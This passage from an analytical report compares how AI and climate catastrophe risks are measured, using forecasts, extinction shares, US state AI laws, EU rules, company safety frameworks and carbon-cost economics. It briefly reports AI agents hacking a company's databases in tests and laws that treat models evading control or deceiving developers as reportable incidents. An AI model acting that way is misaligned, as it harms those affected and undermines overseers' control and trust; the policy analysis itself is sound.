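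Even the rapid figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022, despite the progress in AI since then. The institute surveyed different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. It does suggest that the high expert estimates in 2022 depended a good deal on which experts were surveyed.

Forecasters in the new survey agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before then. As with Ord's point about trial and error, such warnings help only if the smaller disasters come first.

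### How many catastrophes would be extinctions

An extinction threshold leaves out AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the population but not everyone. How much of the risk it omits depends on how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. In the tournament's medians for 2100, extinction made up 18 percent of the superforecasters' AI catastrophe risk and 25 percent of the AI experts'. These shares are only a rough guide to what any individual believed, because each comes from dividing one median by another.

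Other forecasts put extinction at a different share of AI catastrophe risk. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question series called Ragnarök on individual causes of global catastrophe. Hadshar and the institute list its probabilities for AI by 2100 as 3.99 percent for a catastrophe and 1.9 percent for extinction, a share of almost half. Among the tournament's top-scoring superforecasters, the share was 5 percent.

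In the institute's smaller study, the group worried about AI put the chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100 at 32 percent, and the sceptics put it at 1 percent. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20 percent, about five-eighths of its first figure, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, about one-eighth of theirs. Compared with sceptics, people who worry about AI tend to think both that a huge disaster is more likely and that it would more often be final.

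This disagreement comes from different views of what would happen to survivors. Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that forecasters may have given AI the highest extinction risk because it could hunt survivors down. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an argument for extinction needs more than a general claim that AI could do this. It has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence for one step does not establish the rest.

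Even a modest share of extinctions can dominate expected deaths. Let s be the share of AI catastrophes that kill everyone, and f the average fraction of humanity killed by the others. Extinction contributes more expected deaths than all the other catastrophes together if

s > (1 − s) × f.

If extinction makes up 18 percent of the probability of an AI catastrophe, as the superforecasters' estimates imply, it accounts for most of the expected deaths as long as the other catastrophes kill less than about 22 percent of humanity on average. With the experts' share of 25 percent, that limit rises to a third. So someone who counts deaths and accepts these forecasts should still give extinction a lot of attention.

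The tournament's forecasts for nuclear war and AI show the same pattern as the invented hazards A and B. Superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074 percent chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, a fifth of their figure for AI. These forecasts imply that under 2 percent of nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction. The same people's forecasts therefore put nuclear war first at the 10 percent line and AI first at extinction. On expected deaths, AI ranks first if catastrophes that leave survivors kill less than about 14 percent of humanity on average, and nuclear war ranks first if they kill more.

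### Forecasts without frequencies

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from how many houses burned last year, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and some critics think this makes forecasts of them worthless. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, criticizes these estimates. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse, distrust mathematics that makes claims about catastrophe look precise and empirical. They want to examine each route to disaster in turn.

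They also think people have read too much into recent incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked databases at Hugging Face, another AI company. They say every prominent case involved models being tested in conditions meant to find their limits. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. Extrapolating from these cases to extinction goes far beyond anything anyone has observed.

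The two writers object to extinction as the standard for judging AI, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. They cite a 2025 study in which researchers at RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but allowed that hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. Their objection is an argument for a lower threshold or a graded measure, and it would hold even if every p(doom) estimate were accurate.

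*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier RAND report, makes the case against probabilities more carefully. It gives two reasons for not making them its main result. First, the evidence is sparse, and AI in particular is "entirely novel", so even estimates from structured interviews with experts would not inspire much confidence. Second, the hazards come from such different processes that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

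There is good evidence that these probabilities are fragile. When the Forecasting Research Institute questioned the general public about extinction, the median answer dropped from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million after a change in how it asked. Experts often try to avoid such swings by breaking a forecast into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for instance, considered whether AI systems would cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. He gave 65 percent to such systems being feasible by 2070, 80 percent to strong incentives to use them, 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build, and 65 percent to the damage following from all this:

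0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14.

Lowering the probability of each step by ten percentage points gives a result of 6 percent, and raising each by ten points gives 25 percent. Few people can tell by introspection whether their confidence is 65 or 75 percent. The steps are still useful because a critic can see which one to dispute.

Precedents help forecasters agree, but they don't remove disagreement. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a third world war. Its members could draw on past wars and on other people's forecasts of particular conflicts, but their four estimates still ranged from 10 to 40 percent. That factor of four is much smaller than the factor of 170 between the two groups' estimates for AI.

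A government that accepts all these criticisms still has to divide its budget. Suppose it compares the dangers by expected deaths, and a dollar would reduce either danger by the same proportion. The 27 million deaths that heat would cause by 2100 at its present rate equal the expected deaths from a 0.33 percent chance, or about 1 in 300, of an AI killing everyone. A government that puts heat first is therefore acting as though the chance of extinction from AI were lower than 1 in 300, even if no official has written down that estimate for others to criticise.

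Willis and colleagues show how a refusal to estimate can affect policy. They recommend that governments develop plans where an assessment has adequate evidence, and pursue more research and adaptable planning where it does not. Their list of measures for climate change includes scaling up existing ways to respond and recover. For AI, that entry is "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. They did not set out to rank the two risks, but a reader who follows the list will prepare to recover from a climate disaster and not from an AI disaster. Uncertainty about how a disaster would unfold seems a poor reason to leave out general preparations such as food stocks, which could help in many kinds of disaster.

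Although none of these estimates is known to be right, almost any choice from their ranges puts AI ahead of climate change on extinction. The tournament's figures for extinction by AI run from 0.088 percent among the top-scoring superforecasters to 3 percent among the AI experts. Halstead's best guess for climate change is 0.001 percent for any kind of existential catastrophe, and his upper figure, given reluctantly, is 0.1 percent. On expected deaths, AI overtakes heat if the probability of extinction by AI is above 0.33 percent. That threshold is inside AI's range, so these forecasts don't settle which danger ranks first on that measure.

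### Ord and RAND on both hazards

Most forecasts cover AI or climate change but not both. The tournament's list of hazards included AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and natural events such as asteroids, but not climate change. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is the best-known exception. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, so his estimate for AI is 100 times as high. He also put nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, and engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30.

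Ord made both estimates using the same definition, so if he is generally too gloomy, the error may affect both figures and leave their ratio about right. But any blind spot he has also affects the ratio, and no one else's judgement corrects it. An analyst cannot convert his 1 in 10 into a number of deaths, because it covers more than extinction. Astral Codex Ten overlooks this when it compares Ord's total of about 16 percent with the superforecasters' 1 percent for extinction.

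RAND's assessment covers both hazards because Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the US government to assess six dangers, including AI and "sudden and severe" climate change. AEI's *Global Existential Risks* quotes the law's definitions, in which existential risk means human extinction and global catastrophic risk means events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The second definition has no numerical threshold.

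Willis and colleagues grouped death tolls into four bands: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more. Below 80 million deaths, these tenfold steps are finer than the divisions in the actuaries' matrix, although nearly everything in the incident databases and the heat statistics would fall into the lowest band. The bands cover only deaths within a few years. Willis and colleagues recorded how long damage to ecosystems and societies lasts, but not how long a death toll takes to build up.

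On climate change, they considered 2°C of warming likely and thought it would be catastrophic for some places or regions but not for the world. They put the chance of more than 4°C at under 1 percent, close to what Halstead's figures imply, and thought that much warming could be catastrophic. On AI, they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling and called the likelihood of a catastrophe deeply uncertain. Their main concern was that AI would make other dangers worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change itself. An analyst who adds up the six risks will therefore have to decide which one to count a war under if AI helped to cause it.

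### AI and climate change side by side

The table shows these figures and the climate figures from the previous section. Where a cell has two percentages from the tournament, the lower is the superforecasters' median and the higher is the AI experts'.

| Level of loss | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | No count of deaths; more than 1,000 incidents. Grey and Segerie, 2025: reported cases | About 369,900 a year from heat. Lancet Countdown, 2026: death records and models |
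| At least 1 million deaths | No estimate for deaths alone; 21.5% by 2030 for one kind of AI risk if large financial or social harm also counts. Saeri and colleagues, 2026: expert judgement | Already passed, with about 3 million heat deaths from 2016 to 2023. Lancet Countdown, 2026: death records and models |
| At least 10% of humanity | 2.13% or 12% by 2100. Hadshar and the institute, 2022: forecasts. With slow or rapid progress, 2% or 10%. Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: forecasts | Empty |
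| Extinction | 0.38% or 3% by 2100. Hadshar and the institute, 2022: forecasts | No separate estimate; at most 0.001% on Halstead's best guess, 2022: one author's judgement |
| Existential catastrophe | 10% in about a century. Ord, 2020: one author's judgement. 0.12% or 20% by 2100, from sceptics or the worried. Forecasting Research Institute, 2023: forecasts | 0.1% in about a century. Ord, 2020: one author's judgement. 0.001%. Halstead, 2022: one author's judgement |

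Climate change ranks first in the top two rows, and AI ranks first in the bottom two. The order must reverse somewhere between 1 million deaths and extinction, but the table can't show where because the middle row, 10 percent of humanity, has no estimate for climate change. An analyst would learn much more from that estimate than from the other serious omission, the number of deaths AI has caused so far, because that number would almost certainly leave the order unchanged.

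The previous section gave a 27 percent chance of more than 3°C of warming. Climate change would match the superforecasters' 2.13 percent estimate for AI if d, the chance that such warming kills a tenth of humanity, were about 8 percent. It would match the experts' 12 percent if d were 44 percent. People who think global collapse is likely at these temperatures could easily accept the first value of d, and perhaps the second.

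The 2026 survey gives an indirect check. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI. This leaves roughly 5 points for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, so climate change could not rank above AI. In the slow scenario, experts put AI's risk at 2 percent and attributed about 30 percent of the total risk to AI. This implies a total of between 6 and 7 percent, with nearly 5 points from other causes. Climate change would have to account for more than two-fifths of those points to equal AI. These calculations use medians, which need not add up, and some respondents thought AI so entangled with other dangers that almost any catastrophe would involve it.

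Expected deaths do not automatically favour climate change. The tournament's two lines give a minimum for AI, if every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity:

expected deaths ≥ 8.2 billion × P(extinction) + 820 million × [P(catastrophe) − P(extinction)].

By 2100, this comes to about 46 million deaths from AI using the superforecasters' medians, 320 million using the experts', and 21 million using those of the top-scoring superforecasters. For climate change, heat deaths at their present rate would total 27 million, and a d of 1 percent would add about 2 million to account for the chance of a global catastrophe.

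Someone who trusts the AI experts should therefore rank AI first whether they use an extinction threshold or count expected deaths. Even if warming above 3°C were certain to kill a tenth of humanity, climate change would cause only about 250 million expected deaths. With the superforecasters' figures, climate change would match AI's minimum expected deaths if d were a little over 8 percent. With the top-scoring group's figures, climate change already ranks first unless AI catastrophes kill well over a tenth of humanity. The choice of measure changes the ranking only for people who think extinction by AI is fairly unlikely, or who think severe warming is very dangerous.

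The period over which deaths are counted also affects the result. The tournament and the 2026 survey counted only catastrophes that unfold within five years, while the climate figures accumulate until 2100. Famines that killed 820 million people over forty years would reach the 10 percent line in a toll for the century, but neither survey would have counted them. Under the five-year rule, deaths from heat at the present rate would total fewer than 2 million, and the lowest level of loss at which AI might overtake climate change would fall from tens of millions to a few million. Read literally, the rule also includes the roughly 60 million people who die every year anyway. Those deaths amount to almost 4 percent of humanity over five years, so a disaster would need to kill only about another 6 percent to count.

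## The measures that AI law and climate policy use

The 2026 survey counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity. AI laws in three American states now set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The survey's threshold is about 16 million times as high.

### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it, also counts. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

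- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activities and does not count a fall in share prices as lost property. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, set the threshold at 100 people.

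New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same figures and the same three kinds of conduct. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's law is in force now.

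The $1 billion figure is close to the national-risk line that Apollo Research used in its chart of AI scenarios. Unlike the limit lines for chemical plants, the state laws set no maximum probability for a given toll. The risk only has to be "material", which the laws do not define.

These three laws mainly require developers to document and report catastrophic risks. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a new model, and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. None of the laws forbids a release because the risk is too high. But they penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company can be fined for releasing a dangerous model if it promised in its framework not to.

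California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in this group. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The duty to report incidents starts much lower. A developer must tell the state if it loses control of a frontier model and one person is hurt as a result. Even if nobody is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. These lower thresholds make sense for a warning system, which has to pick up incidents such as a minor loss of control before an extinction happens.

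The definition does not depend on whether the harm is permanent. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would meet it even if engineers repaired everything within a month, but an AI that took lasting control of a government without injuring anyone or destroying property would not.

### Europe's lower and vaguer lines

The EU's AI Act uses both graded and threshold measures. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is a graded measure. The Act also defines a "serious incident", which is a threshold. An event crosses it by leading to a single death; serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

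The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models and attaches no number to it. The term covers significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, if the effects can spread at scale. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* gives major accidents as an example, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content, so a model could pose a systemic risk without endangering anyone's life.

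Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give regulators a safety report before they put such a model on the market. They also agree to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The word "irreversible" makes permanence part of the test, but the damage can be small. One power station damaged beyond repair might qualify, although the country could build another. After a blackout, the two-day deadline may pass before engineers know whether the damage is permanent.

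### Two lines at OpenAI

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. The systemic risks it covers include any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. This wording omits serious injuries, which the Californian definition counts, but OpenAI also states that the framework covers everything the Californian law defines as catastrophic.

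OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher threshold. Its April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains that a high threshold helps the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would therefore be catastrophic under the legal framework but would not count as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*.

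Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, nearly the same scale as in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and stated that this included existential risk. Later definitions do not name extinction. It still meets each of their thresholds, but so do events millions of times smaller.

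OpenAI uses the harm threshold to decide which dangers to study, then sorts models into tiers by what they can do, which lets it act before anyone dies. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an "acceptable" level, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model without further protection. The legal framework does not give that level as a probability or a number of expected deaths.

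Permanence has a small role in the 2025 policy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet five criteria to count as a relevant risk, and one of them is that the harm be immediate or irreversible. A sudden disaster therefore meets this criterion even if everyone later recovers.

| Rule | Harm that crosses the line | What follows | Test of permanence |
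|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Same | Incident reports within 72 hours; published framework and yearly outside audits from 2028 | None |
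| EU, serious incident | One death, or serious harm of several other kinds | Report to regulators | Only for infrastructure |
| EU, systemic risk | No number | Risk assessment and safeguards; safety report before release under the code | None |
| OpenAI, legal framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, plus other risks the laws cover | Capability tiers; no deployment above "acceptable" risk | None |
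| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Company safeguards for the capabilities it tracks | Harm must be immediate or irreversible |

### The price of a tonne

Climate policy has a measure with no line in it at all. The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide is expected to do, in today's money. Economists calculate it by simulating the future twice, with the same population, economy and emissions each time except for a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide in one run. They turn the difference in temperature into a difference in damage for each later year, such as lost crops, flooded coasts and extra deaths. Then they discount the later years and add everything up:

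SCC = Σ (Dₜ* − Dₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ.

Here Dₜ* and Dₜ are the damage in year t with and without the pulse, scaled to one tonne, and r is the discount rate. Because climate sensitivity and future economic growth are uncertain, economists repeat the calculation thousands of times with different assumptions and take the average. The result is a graded, marginal measure of expected loss, since it prices the damage from one more tonne rather than from climate change as a whole.

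Estimates of the social cost of carbon convert deaths into money. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a figure of about this size for Americans in its 2023 estimates and scaled it by average income for other countries, so a death in a country one-tenth as rich counted one-tenth as much. This scaling reflects what people can afford to pay for safety, but it differs greatly from the usual graded measure, which counts every death equally. Deaths still made up $90 of the social cost of $185 per tonne in a 2022 estimate by Kevin Rennert and colleagues.

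Discounting has an even larger effect. At 2 percent a year, a loss of $10 million seventy years from now counts as $2.5 million today. At 3 percent it counts as $1.3 million, and at 7 percent as less than $90,000. Economists often build the rate from two parts:

r = ρ + ηg.

The first part, ρ, discounts later welfare simply because it comes later. The second, ηg, reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. Here g is the growth rate of income per person, and η is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With ρ at 0.2 percent, η at 1.2 and g at 1.5 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent. Someone who thinks all generations matter equally can accept the second part but will object to most or all of the first.

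The EPA's central estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $190, using a discount rate that starts at 2 percent. The estimate was $120 with a starting rate of 2.5 percent and $340 with a starting rate of 1.5 percent.

The official US estimate of the social cost of carbon has changed greatly between administrations. The first Trump administration used values of roughly $1 to $7, partly because it counted only damage within the United States. The Biden administration returned to $51 in 2021, and the EPA later adopted $190. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that set the government-wide figure and withdrew its estimates. That May the White House told agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their analyses except where a law plainly required it. Canada adopted values close to the EPA's in 2023.

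### Limits in degrees

International climate policy relies more on thresholds. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Both limits are temperatures, and neither corresponds to a particular number of deaths. As the dispute over the actuaries' matrix showed, readers can make serious mistakes when they pair a temperature with a death toll.

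Harm from warming begins below 1.5°C and doesn't jump when the world reaches that level. In its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC projected that 70 to 90 percent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. The reefs would be in much the same state at 1.49°C as at 1.51°C. Some physical systems may have tipping points, but scientists don't know exactly where they are, and it would be a coincidence if several were at round numbers.

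The temperature limits are useful for other reasons: anyone can check them against thermometer records, and governments can turn them into an emissions budget, because each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Duration also matters more for these limits than for the AI laws, which count only the harm from one incident. Scientists usually judge whether the world has passed 1.5°C by an average over about twenty years, so 2024, the first calendar year above that level, was not enough to show that it had. Passing a temperature limit triggers no penalty, however, and countries write their own pledges, which they revise every five years.

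A government can also use a threshold to set a carbon price. Since 2009 the British government has valued carbon by the cost of meeting its climate targets instead of by the damage each tonne does. In 2021 it set a central value of £241 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. That value would fall if clean technology became cheaper, even if each tonne did as much harm as before.

### When the average has no limit

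Averaging over possible futures works only if an average exists. In 2009 Martin Weitzman, the economist who called warming above 6°C an indisputable catastrophe, argued that one may not exist for climate change. His argument depends on a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

Suppose a person's suffering doubles every time income halves, and the chance that climate change halves incomes n times falls in proportion to 1/n⁴. Going from ten halvings to eleven doubles the harm but divides its probability by only about 1.5. So the eleventh halving adds more to the expected damage than the tenth, each later one adds more still, and the total is infinite. If the chance instead fell to a third with each halving, each step would add two-thirds as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. Weitzman's own version concerned how much people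 today should sacrifice to leave a little more for the future, but it works the same way.

Weitzman expected a fat tail because scientists estimate climate sensitivity from limited data. They are therefore unsure how large their errors are, and allowing for this makes extreme values more likely. From the studies of the time, he put the chance that sensitivity was above 7°C at 5 percent and the chance that it was above 10°C at 1 percent. The IPCC's present range implies only about a 5 percent chance that it is above 5°C. This makes extreme warming less likely but does not refute his result, because that depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink far beyond any warming that people have observed.

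William Nordhaus, the economist who created the DICE model, gave the main reply, which is that Weitzman's result requires harm to grow without limit as income approaches zero. If it did, people should give up almost everything they own to remove the tiniest chance of ruin from any cause, including an asteroid or a particle collider, and people don't do this. If harm has a ceiling, expected damage is finite however fat the tail is. Deaths in the present generation cannot exceed 8.2 billion.

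The reply seems right about infinity, but deciding where to put the ceiling is still difficult. If human extinction is counted as a loss of $600 trillion, as Posner does, a 1-in-100,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $6 billion, and a 1-in-1,000 chance is $600 billion. Someone who also counts future generations would put the ceiling far higher. When this worst outcome dominates the average, the graded measure amounts to a threshold measure expressed in dollars, and the people calculating it face the same disagreements about probability and the value of the future. Weitzman acknowledged that a limit must exist, but thought the answer would remain very sensitive to it.

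### Fifty deaths, extinction and a coal plant

A rule that starts at 50 deaths also covers extinction, but it can lead a regulator to watch for different events than a rule that starts at extinction would. Suppose one AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing a chemical attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths are 0.6 for the first model and 82,000 for the second. A rule that starts at extinction would ignore the first model. The Californian definition clearly covers the first, but lawyers might argue that a 1-in-100,000 chance is not "material" and leave the second out of the company's assessment. If both risks are material, they fall into the same legal category.

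Comparing either model with climate change is harder. At the EPA's $190 per tonne, $1 billion of damage corresponds to 5.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what a large coal-fired power station might emit in a year. On Bressler's estimate, which assumes more warming than now seems likely, those emissions would cause nearly 1,200 extra deaths by 2100. The deaths far exceed California's AI threshold of 50, and the damage equals its $1 billion threshold, but the harm would reach people all over the world for generations, with no single incident to report.

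The state AI laws and the climate estimates also imply different dollar values for human harm. The laws set their threshold at either 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, which works out to $20 million per casualty, though legislators may not have meant the two harms to be equally bad. Dividing the EPA's damage estimate by Bressler's death estimate gives about $840,000 per death, even though the EPA's figure also includes lost crops and flooded homes. Much of the gap comes from discounting and from the lower value the EPA placed on deaths in poor countries.

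To compare the coal plant with an AI model, a government would need the number of deaths the plant causes, not their value in discounted dollars, and the probability of each size of loss from the AI model. The EPA's models can estimate the deaths, but no AI law in the table requires a developer to provide the probabilities.

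## What each measure would fund

To decide how to spend its money, a government needs to know the marginal effect of spending on each risk, which is how much of the expected harm the next dollar would remove. If it knew only the probability of every loss, it could work out the size of each risk, meaning the harm it is expected to do, but some large risks shrink very little with more spending.

Hazards A and B show the difference. A, with its 1 percent chance of killing everyone, has 82 million expected deaths, and B, which cannot cause extinction, has 140 million. Suppose $1 billion would either lower A's probability by 1 percent of itself, from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, or lower each of B's probabilities by 0.5 percent of itself. The money would avert

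A: 0.01 × 82 million = 820,000 expected deaths

B: 0.005 × 140 million = 700,000 expected deaths.

B is the larger risk, but averting an expected death costs less through A, at about $1,220 compared with $1,430 through B. Someone who counts deaths should therefore fund A first, as should someone who cares only about extinction. This holds as long as the billion dollars cuts A by at least 1.7 times the percentage it cuts B.

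The two funders would spend a second billion differently. Suppose a second billion spent on the same hazard does half as much as the first. On A it would avert 410,000 deaths, fewer than the first billion spent on B would, so a funder who counts deaths would give each hazard a billion. A funder who uses an extinction threshold would spend both billions on A, and every later billion too, because spending on B doesn't reduce the risk that the threshold measures.

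With a threshold at existential catastrophe, A and B are equally large risks if a billion deaths have a 10 percent chance of leading to permanent collapse. Because money is half as effective against B, that chance would have to be 20 percent for the first billion dollars to do as much good against B as against A.

### Two lists that overlap

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* sketches a graph of projects, with the expected number of American lives saved per dollar on one axis and the reduction in existential risk per dollar on the other. The table compares common proposals in a similar way, using rough judgements.

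| Project | Effect per dollar on existential risk | Effect per dollar on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) and AI governance | High, if forecasts of extinction are roughly right | High on the same forecasts, low on the most sceptical ones |
| Defence against engineered pandemics | High | High, since much of it also works against natural ones |
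| Refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild | Possibly high | Very low |
| Food production that does not need sunlight | Possibly high | High |
| Preventing nuclear war | Moderate | High |
| Cutting emissions | Low, unless warming makes other dangers much worse | Depends on the cost per tonne |
| Adapting to heat and floods | Low | High in poor, hot countries |
| Malaria nets and other public health | Very low | High |
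| Reducing present AI harms, such as biased hiring | Very low | Very low, because few of these harms are deaths |

Refuges are the clearest case of a project that only a threshold measure would favour. If everyone else died, a refuge for 1,000 people would reduce the death toll by about one part in 8 million. But Rodriguez estimates that 1,000 people would be enough to repopulate the Earth, and if they rebuilt civilisation, the refuge would have prevented the existential catastrophe.

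Preventing nuclear war is closer to the opposite case. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates that this century has about a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war but only a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one.

Present AI harms belong on the graded measure's funding list only if the measure counts harms other than deaths. A company's biased hiring software may keep thousands of people from getting jobs without killing any of them. To count that harm, a funder has to score lost income or unfair treatment and decide how much of it equals one death.

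Emissions cuts compare poorly with global health work on a pure count of deaths. Bressler estimates one extra death by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. At an arbitrary price of $50 a tonne, averting one death would cost about $222,000. For global health work, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) cite a range of $900 to $7,000 per life saved, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Emissions cuts would have to cost less than about $1.60 a tonne to fall within that range.

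This comparison is somewhat unfair to climate work. Bressler's estimate leaves out many climate deaths and the lives that cleaner air would save. A campaign that changes a law or makes clean technology cheaper might also cut emissions for far less than $50 a tonne. Still, someone using a graded measure would not necessarily fund climate work. A small donor who counted only deaths would probably buy malaria nets. If the American government still used the EPA's figure of $190 a tonne, it would value a cut costing $50 a tonne at nearly four times its cost. Its result would differ from the donor's because it would count crops and property as well as lives, and would compare the project with doing nothing rather than with buying malaria nets.

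### A case that counts only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley believe that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and they argue for it without giving future generations any weight. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher line than 10 percent of the population. They take Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war over a century, and treat the three as independent. The chance of at least one is then

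1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent,

or about 1.85 percent per decade. In a world of 9 billion people, this gives each American roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Next, they list projects that the US government could fund for less than $400 billion over the decade. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, AI safety research, arms control, and a network that would watch rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. They assume that the whole list would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest value the saving is worth $1.27 trillion, and if all of it comes ten years later, at a discount rate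 of 7 percent, it is worth

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive now, so the projects pass the test even if the government ignores everyone born later and everyone abroad. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a discount rate of 3 percent and the department's main value of $11.8 million per death, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

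The weak point is their estimate of how much the money would reduce the risk. They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a large number of worlds like ours and claiming that the projects would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it isn't a measurement. A reduction of that size would remove about 5 percent of the risk. If the risk is a tenth as large as they think, removing 5 percent of it would be worth about $65 billion on their cautious assumptions, far less than the projects would cost. On their more generous assumptions, the projects would still be worth more than they cost.

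They also treat Ord's 10 percent for AI as a chance that 5 billion people die, although his figure includes takeovers that most people might survive. The case for the pandemic projects depends least on such numbers. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, cutting that chance to 0.8 percent is worth up to $32 billion a year, and the listed projects would cost less.

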